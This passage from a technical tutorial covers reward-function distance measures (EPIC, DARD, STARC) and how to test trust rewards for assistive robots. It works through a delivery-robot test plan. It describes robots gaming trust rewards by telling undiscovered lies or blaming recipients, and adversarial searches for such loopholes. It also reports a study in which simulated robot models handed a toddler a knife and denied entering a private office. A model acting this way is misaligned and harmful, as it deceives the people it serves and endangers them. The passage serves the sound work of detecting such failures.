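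Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits how much reward a robot can lose by training on one instead of the other. The limit is useful only if the sample used to compute the distance includes the steps that the trained robots would take. They built a reward function called Mirage for a simple maze. It matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave more reward than the goal. With sample steps from a random policy, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, and with steps from an expert it was almost zero. A mixture of the two policies visited the spot more often and gave a distance of 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage averaged a true reward of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. A trust term could have a similar flaw in situations that neither a random policy nor a good one often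 reaches, such as a long series of undiscovered lies.

EPIC's random draws also include impossible steps, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function gives arbitrary values for steps unlike any in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the environment to draw steps that are possible or nearly so.

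"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" uses steps from a random policy to compare two learned rewards for a simulated arm with EPIC and DARD, two measures of the distance between reward functions. Arms trained on the better reward scored 82.3, and arms trained on the worse one scored 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward), while DARD put them in the right order (0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better). DARD works poorly when neighbouring steps all earn nearly the same reward, which could be a problem for trust terms because one short movement rarely changes someone's trust by much.

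Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) introduced STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions. These distances are unaffected by potential-based terms, changes of scale, or how a reward is divided among an action's possible results if the average stays the same. They prove that the distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. Unlike EPIC and DARD, STARC limits the worst-case loss from both above and below, so a small distance guarantees a small loss and a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

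In small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both older measures. STARC was harder to estimate for a simulated arm with continuous movements. The estimate was 0.90 for a pair of equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, and 1.71 for a pair of opposite rewards. Estimates like these can rank rewards, but they are poor measures of the true distance between them.

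### A trust term that the distances miss

Nobody has a true reward function for trust to use as the reference, but a designer can measure the distance between the task reward and the composite reward to see how much difference the trust term makes. For a potential-based trust term, the EPIC distance is zero, and so are the DARD and STARC distances if the designer treats the run as endless. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), which deals with comparisons from few sampled steps, describes this behaviour as essential.

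The answer is not zero when the person and the robot work together for a fixed number of rounds and the final state keeps its potential. In the one-round search mission, a robot advised someone whose trust was 1/3. The table adds the trust term of Guo and colleagues, with ε, their limit on lost task reward, set to 30. It omits a deduction that is the same for both kinds of advice.

| Advice | Expected task reward | Expected trust reward | Total |
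|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −37.9 | 28.2 | −9.7 |
| False | −25.0 | 1.8 | −23.2 |

Adding the trust term changes the best policy from lying to honesty, yet the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without the term is zero. EPIC doesn't detect the change because Gleave and colleagues assume a run that never ends, while this trust term works through the potential left over when the run stops.

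The designer can avoid the problem by comparing totals for whole runs. Gleave and colleagues call this distance *episode return correlation* and calculate it with the same square-root formula as EPIC. For the two average totals in the table, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum, though a real test would use many individual runs. Gleave and colleagues rejected this method for general use because potential-based terms distort it when runs start in different states. Starting every run with the same modelled person at the same level of trust removes that distortion.

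It also helps to include the round number in the state and add a "finished" state after the last round, where every reward is zero. Guo and colleagues' term doesn't subtract the robot's potential on the move into that state, so it no longer counts as potential-based, and the STARC distance between the task reward and the composite reward is above zero. The trajectory alignment coefficient doesn't need these changes if the designer uses the robot's actual totals over finite runs.

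### Tests on the trained robot

A robot can behave badly even when its reward ranks every run sensibly, for instance because the training algorithm never finds the best policy. Five tests on trained policies check for different failures.

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the trust term and retrain | A term that does nothing, or only costs task reward | A term that builds the wrong kind of trust |
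| Use a trust measure that played no part in training | Exploitation of one formula or sensor | Charm or flattery that raises both measures |
| Change the modelled person | Behaviour that depends on one assumption about people | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Search for unreliable policies with high trust rewards | Loopholes that further training might find | Loopholes that the simulator cannot represent |
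| Compare trust with reliability in each task | Overtrust that an overall average hides | Dishonesty that does not affect success |

To test a reward term by removing it, the designer has to retrain the robot from scratch, because a robot that has already learned a habit may keep it after the reward for it disappears. Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a test of this kind and found that their trust penalty had little effect. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so a designer needs about 17 runs with the term and 17 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation.

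Replacing the trust term can be more informative than removing it. If the robot learns the same behavior from a plain bonus for correct advice, the trust term was only rewarding accuracy. This would be the case for the term used by Guo and colleagues.

The new trust measure should have different weaknesses from the one used in training. A robot trained on a running estimate of trust can raise it by telling lies that people don't discover, and a questionnaire might not reveal those lies either. A better test would be to ask people how much they trust the robot, show them a full record of what it did and said, and ask again. A large drop would show that their trust had depended on not knowing something in the record. To test reliance, a designer could use Henrique and Santos's calibration distance, as long as it was not already part of the reward.

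When designers change the modelled person, they should vary the formulas as well as the settings. EED Gym's stress tests vary only the settings. One equation worth changing is in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, where people who choose to control the robot manually trust it even less afterwards, so a robot that loses someone's trust gets fewer chances to regain it. An alternative equation could let people regain trust by taking control for a while and seeing that the robot is sound.

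To search for bad policies, the designer trains an adversary in the simulator to maximise

J_trust(π) − κ · reliability(π)

where J_trust is the total trust reward, reliability is the robot's success rate, and κ (kappa) sets how strongly the search favours failure. Almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense described earlier, so a thorough search will usually find something. How bad it is, and how easily ordinary training could reach it, matter more. Starting some searches from the trained policy gives an idea of the second, because loopholes close to that policy are the ones that a little more training is likely to find. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, since the adversary may have needed more time.

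To compare people's expectations with a robot's performance across tasks, suppose the robot completes 95 per cent of deliveries on the ground floor and 60 per cent upstairs, with equal numbers of each, and people expect 78 per cent on both floors. Their expectation is close to the robot's average of 77.5 per cent, but they overestimate it by 18 percentage points upstairs, where it fails more often.

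### Testing in the wrong setting

All these tests can give false reassurance if the robot behaves differently where people use it. For example, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested five of the company's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when responding to text descriptions of the situations, but when they controlled a simulated robot in those situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

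One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, another model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, so these figures do not estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use.

The study tests models without comparing reward functions, so it cannot show whether a safety or trust term would have made the models better or worse. It is still useful to reward designers deciding where to test, because a robot that answers written questions about a failed delivery honestly may still deny the failure when it has to work out what happened from its own cameras. The robot in the study was simulated, and a physical one could behave differently again.

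### An illustrative test plan for a delivery robot

This example test plan uses invented numbers. A robot carries parcels from an office building's front desk to people on the ground floor and upstairs. After a failed delivery, it tells the desk staff what went wrong. It earns 10 points for each delivery, loses 200 for a collision, and gains 2T points per trip, where T is the staff's estimated trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Each training run lasts up to 50 trips. The designer writes down the test's thresholds before training starts.

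| Where | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Staff rank 12 runs | Coefficient of at least 0.9, and no mistakes about collisions or false reports |
| On paper | Collision rate at which driving still pays | At most 1 in 10,000 trips |
| Simulator | Train 17 robots with the trust term and 17 without | Gap between expected and actual success at least 5 points smaller with the term |
| Simulator | Six kinds of modelled person, 300 failed deliveries each | No false reports |
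| Simulator | 20 searches for bad policies | None with trust above 0.8 and success below 70 per cent |
| Building | Staff predict the next ten deliveries on each floor | Average within 10 points of the success rate on each floor |
| Building | Staff rate their trust before and after seeing the full record | Average drop of at most 5 points out of 100 |

Twelve runs make 66 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.9 allows up to three misordered pairs if there are no ties. The separate rule about collisions and false reports prevents any of these mistakes from being dangerous.

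A calculation shows that the first version of the reward favors lying. In one run, the robot admits that it dropped a parcel, and trust averages 0.70 over the next 20 trips. In another, it blames the recipient, and trust averages 0.85. The lie adds 2 × 0.15 × 20 = 6 points, but the staff rank the honest run higher. A 10-point penalty for each false report would correct the ranking of these two runs but would be too small for a longer run, because the same lie would gain 14.7 points over 49 trips. The trust term can add at most 2 points per trip, or 100 points in a run, so the designer sets the penalty at 120 points and checks reports against the delivery log. A penalty this large need not stop the robot from acting, because the robot can avoid it by telling the truth.

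The collision penalty fails too. A trip earns at most 12 points, so with a penalty of 200, driving can still have a positive expected reward when the robot hits someone on one trip in 18. Meeting the threshold requires a penalty of about 120,000. The designer raises the penalty in stages during training, as Knox and colleagues suggest, and adds a filter that limits the robot's speed near people.

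The simulator has six kinds of people, one for each combination of three responses to distrust and two reactions to a denial. People who distrust the robot may ignore it, do the opposite of what it advises, or stop using it. After a denial, their trust may stay the same or fall. If a robot makes no false reports in 300 failed deliveries with one kind of person, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that it makes false reports in less than 1 per cent of failed deliveries with such people.

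The test in the building needs about 140 deliveries on each floor to measure a success rate near 90 per cent to within five percentage points. Staff make their predictions without seeing the robot's estimate of their trust.

If the robot fails its test in the building, the designer may revise the reward but not the thresholds for passing. The revised robot also needs to be tested with new staff and a different trust measure, because repeatedly choosing between versions by the same staff's answers favors versions that get good answers from those staff, much as training favors behavior that gets a high reward.
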